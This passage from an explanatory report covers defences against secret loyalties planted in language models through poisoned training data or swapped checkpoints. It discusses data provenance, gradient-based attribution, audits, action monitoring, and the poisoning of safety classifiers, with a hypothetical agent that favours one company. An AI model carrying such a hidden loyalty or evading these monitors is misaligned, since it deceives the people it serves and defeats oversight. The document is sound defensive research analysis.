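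Records also make other checks more effective. Once a reviewer finds one bad conversation, the developer can search the few thousand other items from the same contributor or supplier instead of a billion. Someone who knows their name will stay attached to a batch of data also has a reason not to poison it.

A two-person rule protects against executives only if it has no exception for rank and the second person is free to refuse. Banerjee and Aarne warn that many of these measures slow work down. They suggest dividing knowledge of the data filters among several teams so that no insider understands the whole system, but acknowledge that this could make the filters worse and concentrate power in the few people who do understand them. To check that nobody has tampered with the filters, they suggest planting known malicious samples that a working filter should catch.

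Developers can also use provenance to treat risky web text differently without recognizing poison. Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from the main text of a page, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to find newly added comments. These measures would do little against an attacker who owns the website, and developers would lose some good text, since comment sections and open forums contain plenty of it.

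None of this helps much if someone can replace the finished model. Forethought describes three levels of security. At the strongest, a company prevents anyone from swapping a widely deployed model or its prompt, keeps tamper-proof records of all training data, and audits the trained model. At the middle level it does the same without the data records, and at the weakest it only runs audits. In January 2026, the author suspected that frontier companies were at the weakest level, though this was an outsider's guess.

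An insider at such a company might find it easier to train a disloyal copy separately and swap it for the approved model than to plant documents or demonstrations. Banerjee and Aarne propose signing each checkpoint cryptographically and verifying that the deployed model matches the one the company approved. A developer without this protection probably needs it more urgently than a better data filter.

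### Tracing a behavior back to its data

Training-data attribution starts from something a model did and estimates which training examples made it more likely. In one well-known method, which Pruthi and colleagues published in 2020, the influence of a training example $z$ on a piece of behavior $z'$ is

$$I(z,z')=\sum_i \eta_i\,\nabla\ell(w_i,z)\cdot\nabla\ell(w_i,z').$$

Here $w_i$ are the model's weights at the $i$-th saved checkpoint, $\eta_i$ is the learning rate there, and $\nabla\ell$ is the gradient of the training error. The product is large and positive when training on $z$ would push the weights in a direction that also makes $z'$ more likely. If Orrin defended Brindle & Rowe's recalled tea to a customer, a developer could calculate this score for each fine-tuning conversation and read the highest-scoring ones.

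*Follow the Gradient* (2026) addresses the similar problem of tracing a decline in a model's safety back to its training data. Banerjee and Aarne think targeted searches of this kind are more tractable than general filtering, because there may be few truly catastrophic behaviors to look for.

Attribution needs an example of the bad behavior, so a developer that doesn't know the trigger may have nothing to trace. Attribution also needs the exact training data and saved checkpoints, which is another reason to keep good records. Demonstrations should be easier to trace than documents, since they resemble the behavior in format and wording. An article about Orrin's preferences affects its recommendations less directly, and the influence could be spread across thousands of such articles. This expectation is worth testing on models that researchers have poisoned themselves.

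### Testing and watching the model

Questioning a model without looking inside it is a weak test for a narrow loyalty. Lamerton and Roger tried five standard techniques, including direct questions and having the model continue a partly written answer. When the auditor didn't know the principal, none of them revealed the loyalty in any model, even if the auditor knew what activated it. When the auditor knew the principal, direct questions to the 7B model worked best, detecting the loyalty in 17% of attempts. Most of the other techniques detected it in 10% or fewer.

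Tests that examine a model's internal activity may do better. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in the Activation Differences* finds that fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves biases that simple tools can detect by comparing the model's activations before and after training. A developer has both versions and can make this comparison at every stage, while an outside auditor with only the finished model can't. But the result concerns narrow training, and a few hundred poisoned conversations among 100,000 varied ones may leave a much fainter trace. Lamerton and Roger also point to earlier work in which simple probes detected the *Sleeper Agents* backdoors, though it is unknown whether such probes would work on models trained to evade them.

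An auditor won't know whether an insider used documents or demonstrations, so an audit should include tests suited to each. When Sheshadri and colleagues had models continue raw text, this exposed far more of the models trained on documents than of the models trained on demonstrations.

The last chance to catch a problem is when the model acts. Hu and colleagues consider checking actions more practical than guaranteeing clean data, because a backdoored agent must eventually run a command, whatever the trigger was. They suggest running agents in isolated environments with few permissions, asking a person to confirm risky operations, and using classifiers to screen commands before they run. Such controls can recognize an agent downloading and running a program from an unknown server.

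A purchasing agent loyal to Brindle & Rowe is harder to catch, since renewing the company's contract is part of its job. Monitoring would have to compare many decisions, for example by giving the agent the same offers with the suppliers' names swapped and checking whether its choices follow the name or the price. The monitor needs protection too, because about 32 poisoned examples were enough to backdoor a safety classifier. If the same insider can edit the training data of both the agent and its monitor, the monitor isn't an independent check.

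### Do defenders have the advantage?

Some people who work on these defenses argue that a secret loyalty is easier to defend against than misalignment that arises by itself, though they don't claim it is easy. Most of their reasons depend on a particular person having to plant the loyalty for a particular principal.

A developer with as much skill and computing power as the attacker can rehearse the attack by training loyal models itself, studying the traces this leaves, and looking for them in its real models. Even supporters of this idea call it a possibility more than a prediction. A test built on known methods could miss a new one, and the published examples are mostly small models with narrow loyalties.

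Supporters also expect attackers to rely on automated AI researchers for the difficult technical work. The attacker would have to instruct such a system in fairly plain language, so a company could monitor its employees' requests, which is simpler than monitoring everything its AI systems do. This works only if the attacker needs the help and the company logs everyone's requests, including those of its executives. Lamerton and Roger trained their narrow loyalty with standard fine-tuning, so an attacker with modest aims may not need an automated researcher.

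A loyalty planted in one company's model probably won't be in another's, so a customer could have models from several companies check each other's work. This is a good defense against insiders, who usually have access to only one company. It is weaker against outsiders, because several companies may train on the same poisoned web pages. It also fails if one company gets so far ahead that no other company's model can check its model's work.

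Catching an attacker should help with future models too. The company can dismiss or prosecute the person and retrain the model on clean data, whereas ordinary misalignment could return in the next training run for the same reasons. But finding out whom a model favors doesn't establish who made it do so, as Grok 4 shows. A state whose agent loses access can also recruit someone else.

The number of people a model might plausibly be loyal to is limited. A list of leading officials and AI executives might contain about 25 names, and adding everyone with access to the training systems might bring it to between 500 and 2,000. An auditor could test each name, but would have to test it under every condition that might activate the loyalty. With 100 conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, the short list requires 50,000 conversations and a list of 2,000 names requires four million. A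 large developer could probably afford the first. Lamerton and Roger consider searching every combination too expensive for even a moderately broad list and recommend starting with the most plausible ones. If the loyalty activates only after a password, the auditor cannot list the conditions to test, and a model could pass all four million tests because none of them included the password.
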